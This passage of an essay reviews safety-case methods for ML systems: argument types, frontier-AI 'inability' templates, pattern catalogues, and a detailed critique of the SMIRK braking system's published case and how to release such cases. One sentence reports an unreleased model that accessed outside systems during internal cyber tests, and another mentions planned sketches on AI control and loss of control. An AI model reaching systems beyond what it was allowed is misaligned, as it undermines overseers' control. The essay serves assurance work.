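| Comparative | The system is no worse than a baseline | The cart hits no more people than porters pushing carts do |
| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit, or the developer followed a risk framework | Fewer than one collision is expected per million trips |
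| Causal | The developer found the cause of a failure and removed it | New training images fixed the misses of wheelchair users |
| Capability-oriented | Something prevents the system from doing the harm | The motor can't drive the cart faster than 1 metre per second |
| Normative | The developer followed a recognised standard | An assessor confirmed that the brakes meet the standard |

Evidence comes in seven types: tests and user studies, comparisons with a baseline, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real operation, and studies of a model's inner workings. The types overlap by design, since one argument can belong to several.

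Labelling an argument doesn't make it convincing. One of the framework's sample arguments is that a system follows the company's safety framework and that no system that does so poses unacceptable risks. Any company could use this argument by inserting its own name. The conclusion depends on the second claim, which is the one that most needs evidence.

Lee and colleagues combine these types into four patterns. One is for risks that developers discover only through testing, another is for systems that keep changing, and a third is for handling several safety thresholds at once. The fourth is for tasks with no agreed right answer, where a developer argues that the new system is no worse than the old one.

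They tried only the fourth on a real application, a government pilot for evaluating tenders. Two people normally score each tender, and in the pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic tenders, the AI and human reviewers' scores were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two human reviewers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI-based process.

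The numbers don't support such a confident conclusion. Lee and colleagues don't explain exactly what counts as an inconsistency, and the rate can't be based on a simple count of tenders, because 2.8% of 200 is 5.6. If it is based on something similar, the margin of error on the difference is about three percentage points, far more than the 0.2 points between the two results. The top claim also covers safety and fairness, but their figures measure only consistency.

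Consistency with the human reviewer is a doubtful measure of an AI reviewer, because a second reviewer is there to catch the first one's mistakes. An AI reviewer that made the same mistakes as the human would look perfectly consistent.

The acceptance threshold is also unclear. Lee and colleagues set it at 5%, but they apply it in one place to the difference between the two processes and in another to the AI process's own rate of 2.8%. If it applies to the difference, inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8% and still pass. Their review criticised other safety cases for leaving acceptance criteria underspecified, and their templates require authors to state a threshold. But an author can state one without justifying it, as they do in their own example, which doesn't explain why 5% is acceptable.

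### Templates for frontier AI

Developers can use the best-known template for frontier AI to argue that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) apply this "inability" argument to hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). A developer splits the claim that a model's cyber capabilities pose no unacceptable risk into increasingly specific sub-claims and supports each with evidence, mainly from tests of what the model can do.

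The template is presented as a proof of concept whose specifics remain uncertain. The hardest part of any inability argument is interpreting failure. A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it poor tools and too little time. A developer can easily fill in the test score, but also has to convince readers that determined attackers wouldn't get more out of the model than the testers did.

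A template of this kind can also become unusable. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* described its template as suitable for some systems at the time. A developer whose model has the dangerous capability couldn't use it and would have to argue from safeguards or restrictions instead. For example, OpenAI would have had trouble making an inability argument for the unreleased model that accessed outside systems during the company's internal cyber tests in 2026.

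The AI Security Institute has also worked on those other arguments. Its *Safety Cases* page lists five publications from December 2024 to June 2025, including the inability template, one sketch about controlling AI, another about aligning it through debate, and an example about safeguards against misuse. According to Lee and colleagues, the misuse example combines descriptions of likely attackers, attempts to break the safeguards, and the organisation's response plans.

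In *Safety cases at AISI*, the AI Security Institute said it planned to write sketches for models more advanced than any that existed at the time, focusing on autonomy and loss of control, so nobody could yet have collected the evidence. Readers can still check whether the planned evidence would be enough and find missing branches in the argument, and developers can learn what experiments to run. But even a well-written sketch doesn't show that any of those experiments would succeed.

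### Public catalogues

Patterns for older kinds of software are easier to find. Kelly compiled the first catalogue. *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, by Hawkins and Kelly, later provided a set of patterns that developers can combine into a larger argument about software.

Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz (2017) compiled the broadest collection in *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue*. They analysed 31 sources and selected 45 patterns, leaving out those specific to one industry unless the source explained how to adapt them. Kelly wrote or co-wrote the sources of 22 of the 45 patterns.

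Most argument patterns used to be available only as figures in papers, so users had to re-enter them piece by piece. Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz entered a catalogue of 45 patterns, with more than 1,300 elements in total, into the web tool NOR-STA. Anyone could read the catalogue, and registered users could copy patterns directly into their own cases.

The patterns' instructions were less complete than their diagrams. Some sources described when to use a pattern, the consequences of using it and where it had been used. For 18 of the 45 patterns, the source gave only the structure, which gives users little help in recognising when the argument doesn't fit their system.

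Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz tested their catalogue on a public case for a generic pain-medication pump, which Kansas State University had written as a model for manufacturers. The case had about 750 elements but was incomplete, because many details depended on the design of a particular pump. Adding one of the patterns showed that the case didn't explicitly define the pump's intended use and environment. A pattern can therefore expose an omission even in a large case. But Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz were testing their own catalogue, and they didn't measure how much time it saved.

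The catalogue's current state is unconfirmed. It also predates AMLAS, so a developer of an ML component would need newer sources. A repository at Gdańsk University of Technology recorded 168 downloads of the paper, but this is a weak sign of interest because people can download a paper without using its patterns.

### Do people reuse patterns?

Researchers disagree about how widely argument patterns are used. Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz wrote in 2017 that practitioners had accepted them and used them widely in various industries. In 2020, Habli and colleagues wrote that very little reuse had been reported, particularly between organisations, mainly because few people publish their experiences.

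Both could be right if companies reuse patterns internally and don't write about it. But the earlier claim has weak support. Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz cite three works for it, and elsewhere in their paper they describe two of those as proposing patterns for the car and nuclear industries. That doesn't show that anyone else adopted the patterns. Habli and Hawkins co-wrote AMLAS, which came out soon afterwards, so they had good reason to mention successful reuse if they knew of any.

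Odu and colleagues counted 92 studies of patterns, with publication peaking at 12 studies in 2014. This count doesn't measure reuse, because a paper may propose a pattern that nobody uses again. It also excludes theses and technical reports, where several of the main catalogues appeared.

Of the 192 authors in their data, 154 contributed to only one of the 92 studies, and the rest worked mostly in separate groups with limited links between them. This fits Habli and colleagues' impression that patterns rarely spread between organisations, although people can reuse a pattern without writing a paper with its inventors.

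In 2020, Habli and colleagues could hardly find published examples of organisations reusing patterns from the University of York. Later work provides some, as the SMIRK team in Sweden and the two master's students in Toronto all used York's AMLAS. Lee and colleagues also list a 2025 safety case for deploying AI in prostate cancer diagnosis, which is closer to everyday use than a model car. Two people who wrote AMLAS helped write that safety case, however, so even if it reuses AMLAS, it is little evidence of whether outsiders can.

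These examples all come from research and don't show whether patterns save companies work. Sharing a pattern may take little effort, but its benefit to the next user is still mostly assumed. Researchers could test this by comparing teams with and without a pattern, as they could for language models, and by counting the hazards that each argument missed.

### Making patterns more informative

A company could make a pattern more useful without releasing the evidence behind it by adding the number of tests its assessor accepted, the claims the assessor first rejected, and the reason for each threshold. The hospital cart's maker might write that its assessor rejected a single detection rate and asked for separate results for people using wheelchairs, walking frames and crutches. This would help the next developer more than another blank in the template, and it would reveal no images or code.

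Some of these notes would still be sensitive, such as advice to look for people lying in the road. The company could make that note vaguer ("include unusual postures"), but then other developers might not realize that it covers people lying down.

Another option is to share a worked example that an industry can use as a standard. *Towards Patterns for a Reference Assurance Case for Autonomous Inspection Robots* (2025) proposes building such "reference assurance cases" from patterns. If the example included realistic test results, readers could see what sufficient evidence looks like, but someone would still have to show that the results were good enough for a real robot.

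Lee and colleagues suggest a registry where government agencies and oversight bodies could store and share verified safety cases. Its users could see, for example, that one developer tested a detector on 5,000 images and another on 50,000, and ask why. Developers without access to the registry would learn from those comparisons only if the agencies published their findings.

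## A complete open example: the SMIRK emergency braking system

Borg and colleagues adapted all six AMLAS patterns to SMIRK, a simulated emergency-braking system, and published the argument along with the images and the trained model. Anyone can therefore recount the test results and check whether this particular detector misses people, which isn't possible with an argument pattern alone. In a recount, SMIRK rejects far more images of a construction worker than of a businesswoman or a child, which suggests a weakness that the team's own summary overlooks.

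### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK assists a human driver on country roads. It can't steer, and it does nothing until a collision is near. In the simulator, it controls the brakes of an Audi A4 that has a radar and one forward-facing camera:

1. The radar tracks objects ahead. Software calculates how soon the car would hit each one if both kept their speed and direction, and continues only if the answer is less than four seconds.
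2. The latest camera image goes to YOLOv5, a neural network that examines the whole image in one pass. It draws a box around anything it takes for a pedestrian and gives the box a confidence score. SMIRK ignores boxes that score below 0.448.
3. An autoencoder, which is a second neural network, checks whether the object resembles the training images. It compresses the contents of the box to about a thirtieth of their size and then tries to rebuild them. Because it learned to do this on the training images, it rebuilds familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. SMIRK rejects the object if the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original.
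4. A few hand-written rules catch absurdities, such as a pedestrian flying through the air.
5. SMIRK brakes with full force.

The safety case covers steps 2 to 4. Steps 3 and 4 make up the "safety cage" mentioned earlier. Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it, whatever later images contain.

The team tried several ways of feeding images to the autoencoder. When it received the whole camera image, it detected nightfall and heavy fog but not a cone on the road, because the cone took up too little of the image. It now receives only the contents of the box, stretched to the proportions of an average pedestrian.

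SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. The car drives at 70 km/h or less. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. SMIRK isn't designed to recognise people who are sitting or lying down. A car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which probably explains why most of the requirements apply only within 80 metres.

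In a hazard workshop, the partners identified two dangers: SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that isn't one, which the team calls ghost braking. They judged a missed pedestrian to be more severe, but the driver can still brake in that case, whereas the driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking. For this reason, the team later accepted more missed pedestrians in return for less ghost braking.

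### What the team released and who reviewed it

The journal article contains 30 of the 34 AMLAS artefacts. The team released the other four (the trained model and the three data sets) separately. The code repository holds the test reports, the full description of the ODD, and the simulator scenarios as runnable files. RISE provides separate commands for generating images, evaluating the detector, testing the autoencoder and running the simulator. A reader who only wants to count the detections again needs the images and the model, but not the commercial simulator.

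The team generated the images with scripts, using eight people from the simulator's catalogue. Each person crosses the road or walks along it in 616 short scenes, with different speeds, angles and distances. Five geometric shapes stand in for everything on the road that isn't a pedestrian. No person or shape appears in more than one data set:

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
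| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This split makes the verification test harder, because the detector was not trained on any of the people in it. But it also means the detector learned to recognize pedestrians from images of only three people.

Inspectors from the partner organisations reviewed the specifications. Their inspection of the system requirements led to two additions, which require SMIRK to recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. The developers of AMLAS gave the team a workshop on their method. Borg and colleagues also count the journal's peer review of their article as part of the safety case's evaluation. They don't report a review by a regulator or an independent safety assessor.

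Engineers from Infotiv, who had not worked on the model, led its verification. The final system tests were less independent. The article's first three authors, who all worked for organisations that had developed the model, met and decided that SMIRK had passed the tests of its two main ML requirements.

### Following one claim to its evidence

SMIRK's requirements limit false detections to 0.1% per image within 80 metres. False detections include badly fitting boxes around real pedestrians. The team measures fit by dividing the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box by the total area the two cover, and the result must be at least 0.5.

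The safety argument starts from the claim that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements within the ODD. The team turns those requirements into two for the ML component, which must recognise pedestrians and reject objects unlike the training data. They make these more specific with numerical limits, including the 0.1%. In the verification argument, they claim that the model meets the limits when tested on data its developers never used, and cite the test results.

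The argument is easy to follow down to this point, but it has two flaws. First, the diagram cites the safety cage itself as evidence that SMIRK rejects unfamiliar objects, although a design isn't evidence that the design works. Second, the team's list of artefacts that complete the verification argument omits the verification results, though readers can still find them because the diagram cites them.

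Borg and colleagues chose the confidence threshold of 0.448 so that false detections came to 0.1% on images set aside from the development data. That is exactly the limit, although they describe it as leaving a safety margin. The only shape in those images was the cylinder. In the internal tests with spheres and cones, the false detection rate rose to 0.42%, and on the verification data it was 0.21%. Only adding the autoencoder brought the rate below the limit.

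| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The autoencoder cut SMIRK's false detections from 330 to 23 out of 158,066 images, but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927 out of 92,592 images, almost eighteen times as many. The miss rate was still less than half the limit, so the team counted both requirements as met.

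Whether that is good enough depends on the limits. The team took the 93% limit from an example in AMLAS and reports validating it in a feasibility analysis and system tests, but doesn't explain why missing one pedestrian image in fourteen would be safe.

The false-detection limit has a different problem: the rate depends on how many shapes the data set contains. Of the 208,884 images in the verification data, 207,884 come from scenes with people, which leaves only 1,000 from scenes with a cube or pyramid. Across all distances, the detector on its own made 990 false detections. Of these, 534 came from the scenes with people, mostly badly fitting boxes around distant children, so the other 456 must have come from the shapes. The detector therefore falsely detected a pedestrian in about 46% of the images from scenes with a cube or pyramid.

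The overall rate was small mainly because the test images contained so few shapes to mistake for people. If the team had generated twice as many scenes with shapes, the rate would have nearly doubled without any change in the model. Meeting a limit of 0.1% per image is weak evidence that ghost braking will be rare unless the test images contain other objects about as often as the road does.

The autoencoder looks better on this count because it rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had misclassified as a person, which is more impressive than a fall from 0.21% to 0.015%. But the evidence comes from 40 scenes with two shapes, so it doesn't show how the autoencoder would handle other objects, such as a deer.

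### Twenty-five pedestrian scenarios and two collisions

The image tests measure whether the detector finds people, and the system tests measure whether the car brakes for them. The team varied six features of an encounter, such as the pedestrian's appearance, the crossing angle and the car's speed, which gives 2,430 combinations. It then used pairwise testing, in which a small set of scenarios should include every pair of values from different features at least once. For example, at least one scenario should have a child and a fast car, and at least one should have a child walking diagonally. This produced 25 pedestrian scenarios. Another 13 scenarios put a shape in the car's path, and the team repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% in distances, speeds and angles.

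SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, each time at the first image after the radar warning. It never braked for a shape. In two of the pedestrian scenarios, the car still hit the person:

| Scenario | Starting distance | Car's speed at the start | Speed at collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: a woman runs towards the car | 20 m | 16.00 m/s (58 km/h) | 15.99 m/s |
| 9: a woman crosses diagonally towards the car | 15 m | 11.00 m/s (40 km/h) | 3.11 m/s |

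SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, including when braking can make the collision less severe but not prevent it. Under the test plan, SMIRK passes if it starts braking, whether or not it prevents the collision. This is a fair way to judge the ML component, which can't do more than recognise the pedestrian immediately, but it wouldn't be enough for the safety case of the whole car.

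The result of scenario 5 needs more explanation than Borg and colleagues' comment that SMIRK braked but barely reduced the speed. A car braking hard on dry asphalt typically loses 8 m/s of speed every second. At that rate, and if the woman was running at 3 m/s, a car that started braking 20 metres away would have hit her at about 3 m/s, or at about 11 m/s if the brakes took half a second to respond. A collision at 15.99 m/s means that the brakes had hardly begun to work.

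The detector is probably not the cause, because the brake signal followed the radar warning with no measurable delay. But that measurement starts at the warning and ends at the brake signal, so it wouldn't reveal a late warning or slow brakes in the simulator. Someone with the simulator could rerun the scenario to find out which of these was the cause.

The 25 scenarios also can't cover every pair of values, although the team says they do. Six kinds of pedestrian and five crossing angles make 30 pairs, and each scenario can include only one of them. For instance, the published list has no scenario in which the construction worker walks straight towards the car. In about half the scenarios, the car's starting speed in the results is outside the planned range. The plan for scenario 6 was 15 to 20 m/s, but the results give 3.73 m/s. The results also give starting speeds below 36 km/h in 14 of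 the 25 scenarios, although the ODD allows up to 70 km/h. The runnable files in the repository should show whether the plan or the results table is wrong.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

The figures in this section come from the accepted manuscript of December 2022. The journal may have corrected some of the tables, and the test reports in the repository are more detailed, so anyone who wants to cite an error should check those reports first.

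One table gives 2,972 missed pedestrians within 50 metres for the detector with the autoencoder, but another gives 2,927. The second figure is correct. Without the autoencoder, the detector found 86,847 of these pedestrians and missed 165, for a total of 87,012. With it, the detector found 84,085, so it missed 2,927. The other figure is the correct number of misses for 80 metres, which someone evidently copied into the wrong row. The error doesn't affect the safety claim, because the miss rate rounds to 3.4% either way.

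A second discrepancy could turn a pass into a fail. Requirement SYS-PER-REQ4 covers sequences of five consecutive images, which last half a second. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in two or more images in at most 1% of these sequences, but the results tables use a limit of 3%. On the verification data, the figure was 0.13% for the detector alone, which meets both limits, and 2.3% with the autoencoder, which meets only the 3% limit.

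The 3% is unlikely to be a mistake in a single table cell, since it appears in the tables for both the internal tests and the verification, and again in the text. Perhaps the team changed the limit and forgot to update the requirement. If the team intended 99%, the component fails one of its requirements, and the claim that it meets all of them is false. The team could set a looser limit, but it would have to explain why that is safe.

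This is the only requirement that deals with repeated misses. If SMIRK's misses were independent, about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure is about six times as high, so the misses come in runs, as they would for the invented hospital cart.

### Who the autoencoder rejects

More importantly, readers can use the published tables to check which images the autoencoder wrongly rejected. All 2,762 were of pedestrians within 50 metres of the car.

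| Person in the verification data | Correct detections lost to the autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Construction worker | 2,546 |
| Child | 203 |
| Woman in business clothes | 13 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the losses. Borg and colleagues label this row "males", though he is the only man in the verification data. They don't report how many images show him within 50 metres, but all three people went through the same 616 scenes, so he should appear in about a third of the 87,012 pedestrian images at that distance, or 29,000. On that estimate, the autoencoder makes SMIRK miss him in nearly 9% of those images. The team's own method, which also counts images without a pedestrian, gives just over 8%. Both figures are above the 7% limit.

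The likely cause is that the autoencoder is designed to reject whatever doesn't resemble the training images, and the three people in those images wore ordinary clothes. But road workers are part of SMIRK's ODD, and they are more likely than most people to be standing on a country road.

The team did look for groups that SMIRK handles badly. It singled out children as "the most troublesome slice" and showed that SMIRK meets the limits for them, with a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. Children were a sensible choice for the detector alone, which has trouble recognising them from far away. But once the autoencoder is added, the construction worker scores lowest of the three on the accuracy measure the team chose. The inspectors had added a requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, and this should have prompted the same check for him.

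The danger depends on the car's speed. Above about 45 km/h, a car is more than 50 metres from a stationary person when the four-second warning comes. The autoencoder made no wrong rejections beyond 50 metres, so SMIRK would normally be braking before the car came closer. At lower speeds, or if the worker steps out late, the first check happens within 50 metres, where a single wrong rejection makes SMIRK ignore the worker for the rest of the encounter.

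The system tests were too few to reveal this. The construction worker appears in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios and in the four randomised versions of them, and SMIRK braked every time. If it failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters, it would still pass all eight tests almost half the time. Someone with the images, the detector and the autoencoder could measure the true rate, then add construction workers to the training images to see whether the problem disappears.

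Two other checks gave less worrying results. The team's evidence that its data are balanced by age and gender covers all the data sets combined, in which one person in eight is a child. The development data include only two men and one woman. Still, the detector and autoencoder together found the child in 99.4% of images with a child within 80 metres, so leaving children out of the development data seems to have done little harm at that range. The team also understates how well the detector works, because its 96.1% figure is a share of all images, including 5,880 without a pedestrian. In images with a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detector finds the pedestrian 99.9% of the time alone and 98.0% of the time with the autoencoder.

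### What the simulator leaves out

Scripts place every object in SMIRK's simulated world, and little varies besides the people, the shapes and the clouds. This makes the images easy to produce and their labels exact, but it leaves very few examples of things that aren't pedestrians. Only about 2% of the development images have no pedestrian, and about 0.2% contain a cylinder. Borg and colleagues found that these few cylinders were essential for teaching the detector to tell people from shapes. They consider how to specify such examples in simulated data an unsolved problem. A camera on a real country road would record signposts, animals and bushes without anyone having to specify them.

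The pedestrians also vary little. SMIRK's data requirements call for partly hidden pedestrians, but the scenes contain no other objects, so pedestrians are hidden only when they are partly outside the image. In the verification data, the detector missed pedestrians in 165 of 1,031 such images, and in 226 with the autoencoder. The team recorded this weakness in its log of erroneous behaviour. The more familiar danger of a child stepping out from behind a parked car is outside the ODD.

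The simulated radar is simpler than the camera images. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share a simple spherical one. A child might reflect less of a real radar's signal than an adult and so trigger a later warning. The camera system would start only after that warning. The tests can't reveal such a difference, and the team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

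The car stood still while the team generated the images, and SMIRK has never run in a real vehicle. Results might differ even in another simulator. In an earlier study involving some of SMIRK's developers, very similar scenarios produced considerably different results in two simulators. The developers recommend porting SMIRK to other simulators and comparing simulated tests with controlled physical tests.

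## How to release a complete case for reuse

A team that wants to release a complete safety case can learn from SMIRK's successes and mistakes. The team has to make several of the most important choices before anyone writes the argument, because partners' objections and third-party licences are hard to deal with at the end.

### Choosing the system

An open demonstrator contains none of the trade secrets found in an industrial system, but it may reveal little about real products. Researchers have wanted better demonstrators since at least 2018, when *Dronology* proposed an open drone project as a shared research environment because the lack of one was "a significant impediment to research".

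A complete case needs the system's ML model and data released along with its code. According to AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, the driving systems OpenPilot and Baidu Apollo have open-source code, but researchers can't study their ML models or data sets. An outsider can write a filled-in safety argument for such a system, as Odu did for part of Apollo, but can't release the system's data and model.

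SMIRK's developers sometimes chose ease of reuse over realism. They wrote it in Python, which Borg and colleagues admit isn't ideal for safety-critical software, because most researchers know the language. But the braking tests need a commercial simulator. In its *Frequently Asked Questions about the GNU Licenses*, the GNU Project advises people whose free program depends on a proprietary library to mention the drawback in the README file and ask others to help replace the library. The same advice makes sense for a simulator, although a new project could avoid the problem by choosing a free one.

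A company could also release the case for a discontinued product. The hospital cart's maker, for example, might publish the case for its previous model, whose design is worth less to competitors. But if hospitals still use that model, the company's lawyers will have the same worries as before.

### Settling names, ownership and liability

SMIRK's partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who did what. Before work starts, another team could establish who wants credit, who approves the release and who replies when a reader finds a fault. It could also agree how to describe the qualifications of anyone who stays anonymous.

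Anyone releasing a case also needs to settle who owns the copyright. The GNU Project warns that a university or employer may claim the copyright in what its people write, and recommends getting a signed disclaimer from an authorised officer, who is usually not the writer's boss or professor. It suggests asking when the program is only half finished, because the developer has more leverage then. The same probably applies to a safety case, since an employer that already has the finished case has less reason to agree to publication.

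RISE warns users that they rely on the SMIRK repository, including its safety guidelines, at their own risk. But the disclaimer names only RISE, not the partner companies, as protected. Partners who want protection should check that the wording covers them and ask a lawyer how enforceable it would be.

People who promote the case also have to describe it accurately. AI Sweden writes that SMIRK's argument and artefacts constitute "proof that SMIRK's ML component has achieved its safety goals". Borg and colleagues claim only to have shown sufficient evidence for a simulated system in a very restricted environment, and even that claim is doubtful for construction workers. A short, author-approved description that includes the case's limits would help prevent such overstatement.

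### Licensing each part

A safety case for an ML component mixes code, a trained model, data and text, and one licence rarely suits all four.

| Part | SMIRK's terms | What a new project should state |
|---|---|---|
| Code | GPL-3.0 | Which files the licence covers, and the licences of outside components |
| Trained model | In the GPL-3.0 repository | Whether users also get what they need to retrain it |
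| Images | Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0, with access for AI Sweden's partners | Who can download them, and whether companies can use them |
| Argument and documents | In the GPL-3.0 repository, and printed in the journal article | Whether someone who adapts the argument has to share the result |

The GPL lets people sell copies of SMIRK's code and keep their own changes private. If they distribute a changed version, they have to share the source code and put their name on the version so that users can tell it from the original. They can't hand out copies under a nondisclosure agreement. The original developers can't make citation a condition of the licence, so RISE can only request it.

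The GPL is harder to apply to documents. The GNU Project's *Applying Copyleft To Non-Software Information* explains that the license can cover any work that copyright protects. "Source code" then means "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". For a GSN diagram, that is presumably the editable file rather than a picture of it. For a trained model, it could be the weights, which people can adjust directly, or the images and scripts needed to retrain it.

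It's also unclear exactly what SMIRK's licence covers. Borg and colleagues say in their abstract that both the system and the safety case are under an open-source licence, but in their data statement they mention the GPL only for the source code. The GNU Project recommends putting an explicit notice in every file, because a licence file alone doesn't establish which other files it applies to. If a file can't hold a notice, the notice can go in the same folder.

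Suppose a car maker adapts SMIRK's argument for its own braking system and sends the result to a customer in confidence. If the new argument counts as a modified version of SMIRK's, the GPL forbids the confidentiality agreement. If the car maker took only the general reasoning and wrote its own text, the GPL probably doesn't apply. Between these two cases, it is unclear whether it applies. *Re: GPL for documentation ?* (2005), a message on a Debian mailing list, describes such judgements as hard whether or not code and text are mixed, and suggests that authors add a note explaining how they believe the GPL applies to their work. SMIRK's developers could add such a note with very little effort.

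A Creative Commons licence is simpler for the argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group releases its guidance under CC BY 4.0, which lets people adapt it for any purpose if they credit the group, include the licence details and say whether they changed anything. Under those terms, the car maker could keep its version confidential. The disadvantage is that it wouldn't have to share any improvements.

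AI Sweden gives only its partners access to SMIRK's images, although RISE researchers describe all the training data as publicly available, and Borg and colleagues say the same of all the data in their study. SMIRK is therefore at level 5 on the scale of disclosure for those partners. Other readers get the argument, the documents, the code and the model, but to recount the detections they would have to obtain the images from someone else or regenerate them with the commercial simulator.

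The images are licensed under CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets anyone who has them share them for non-commercial purposes. A partner could therefore pass a copy to an outside researcher unless its agreement with AI Sweden forbids this. For companies, the restriction to non-commercial use is a bigger problem than access, because they could use SMIRK's code in a product but not the images. RISE also needed the agreement of ESI Group, which makes the simulator. A team that plans to publish simulated data should read the simulator's licence before generating the data.

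Components from outside a project have their own licences. SMIRK's detector uses YOLOv5. Blok's *LICENSE* (2021), a file uploaded with a copy of the YOLOv5 code, gives the licence as GPL-3.0. According to Microsoft, the package has since moved to AGPL-3.0, which adds duties for people who offer a modified program over a network. Ultralytics' *License YOLO* explains that companies that don't want to open their whole project can buy a different licence from the owner. SMIRK's list of requirements allows any version of YOLOv5, although a separate lock file specifies a single version. Someone who updates the packages could therefore take on new legal terms without noticing.

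PyTorch-Wildlife, Microsoft's software for wildlife images, has a permissive MIT licence, but the models it offers have various other licences, so Microsoft lists each model's licence separately. A safety case could list the licences of its artefacts in the same way, with one line for each.

### Publishing an argument that software can read

Borg and colleagues print SMIRK's argument as diagrams, which are easy for people to follow. A release should also include the argument as structured data, because a program can't check the diagrams for missing evidence.

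The main standard for this is the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the Object Management Group (OMG), a standards consortium. A metamodel defines what kinds of element a model can contain and how they connect. SACM has separate parts for the argument, the artefacts and the terminology. For the hospital cart, the argument part would contain the claim that the detector finds people, the artefact part would contain the test report, and the terminology part would define "person". That definition could include people in wheelchairs, so testers would know to check whether the detector finds them.

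OMG's conformance rules require software that follows the argument part of SACM to import and export arguments as XMI, a text format for exchanging models. In principle, a reader could then open a case in a different tool from the one an engineer used to write it. Before the release, a team should open the exported file in a second tool and check that nothing is missing.

The standard also changes. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists six formal versions since 2013, the latest being 2.3, and a September 2026 beta of 2.4. Authors should use 2.3 for now and record the version in the file. They may also have to work out some details themselves, because people who helped develop SACM concede that the specification doesn't explain in detail how to use it.

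A small team could start with something simpler. This invented text format holds one branch of the cart's GSN diagram, with an objection to it:

```
goal: G2
  text: The detector finds a person within 4 metres in at least 99% of frames
  supported_by: Sn1
  challenged_by: Ob1

solution: Sn1
  text: Corridor test report
  file: corridor-test-v3.csv
  checksum: 7d1ac4...

objection: Ob1
  text: 25 of the 28 misses are people in wheelchairs
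  status: open
```

A short program could draw the diagram from this file and list every goal with no solution and every open objection. People would still have to judge whether each solution is any good. The format isn't a standard, so the release would have to include an explanation of it. But people could still read the file in a plain text editor in twenty years, whereas specialised tools disappear. NASA describes one such tool, CertWare, as a prototype that lets several people edit a safety case and track changes. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises authors to consider how long their tools will remain supported, since people need the case for as long as the system exists.

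Structured data could also prevent errors such as SMIRK's two different limits on repeated misses. If the team had stored the limit once and generated both the requirement and the results table from it, the two limits would have matched.

### Linking claims to fixed versions

Readers need to know that the released model is the one that passed the tests. Borg and colleagues help by giving each of the 34 AMLAS artefacts a letter code and listing where to find it. Readers can also trace changes to the evidence on GitHub through individual commits, which are saved versions of the files.

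The list is less helpful for the artefacts outside the article. It gives the model's location as "GitHub repo" and the three data sets' location as "AI Sweden", with no version for any of them. The SMIRK repository had no formal releases when an outside index of research software last checked, and RISE's citation file gave the version as 0.99, dated June 2022. The accepted manuscript dates from December 2022, so a reader has to work out which of the saved versions the article describes.

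The images have a version problem as well. Borg and colleagues give their size as 185 GB, but AI Sweden gives 120 GB. The verification data contain about 208,000 images of three people, so there should be roughly 554,000 of all eight. At the file sizes AI Sweden lists, these would take up about 170 GB. The 120 GB figure might be the compressed size, or AI Sweden might hold fewer images than the team used.

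A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one pixel of an image almost certainly changes the code. If the authors print the checksum beside each claim that relies on the file, readers can calculate the checksum of their own copy to check whether they have the same file. For the software, the authors can give the identifier of the exact commit and include a list of package versions, such as SMIRK's lock file.

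A case with fixed versions can still be updated. If the cart's maker retrains the detector, it should add a new test report and keep the old one. Readers can then see which claims depend on the new model and whether anyone repeated the tests.

### Including failures and objections

Readers can criticise a case much more effectively if they know what went wrong during its development. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group expects an assurance case to document known deficiencies, the limits within which it is valid, and the history of design decisions, including trade-offs.

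SMIRK has some of this. For instance, Borg and colleagues explain how they chose between candidate models. By default, YOLOv5 bases 10% of a model's score on its performance when boxes need to fit only loosely, and 90% on its average performance over ten levels of fit, from loose to very tight. The team used only the loose-fit score because it was easier to interpret. Readers concerned that a model chosen this way could place pedestrians inaccurately can check the published results, where the largest position error on the verification data was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50.

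Numbering the tests in advance makes it harder to leave out bad results. SMIRK's 76 scenario tests are all numbered, so a missing one would be noticeable. The article gives detailed results for 25 and reports only that the other 51 passed. The full report is in the repository.

Published cases include rejected arguments less often than failed tests. The working group's guidance includes a paper on dialectic argument, in which authors record the objections to a claim along with the support for it. The objection in the cart's file is an example. Once the detector has been retrained on images of wheelchair users, the maker should keep the objection, mark it "answered" and link to the new results, so that the next developer can see a mistake to avoid. Inspection records are useful for the same reason. SMIRK's reviewers compiled all their issues in protocols, and a list like that shows which doubts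 the authors accepted and which they dismissed.

Unfixed security weaknesses are an exception, and the authors can add them after the repair.

### When full release is impossible

An organisation that can't publish everything can redact the case, show all of it to selected researchers, or write a similar case for a fictional system.

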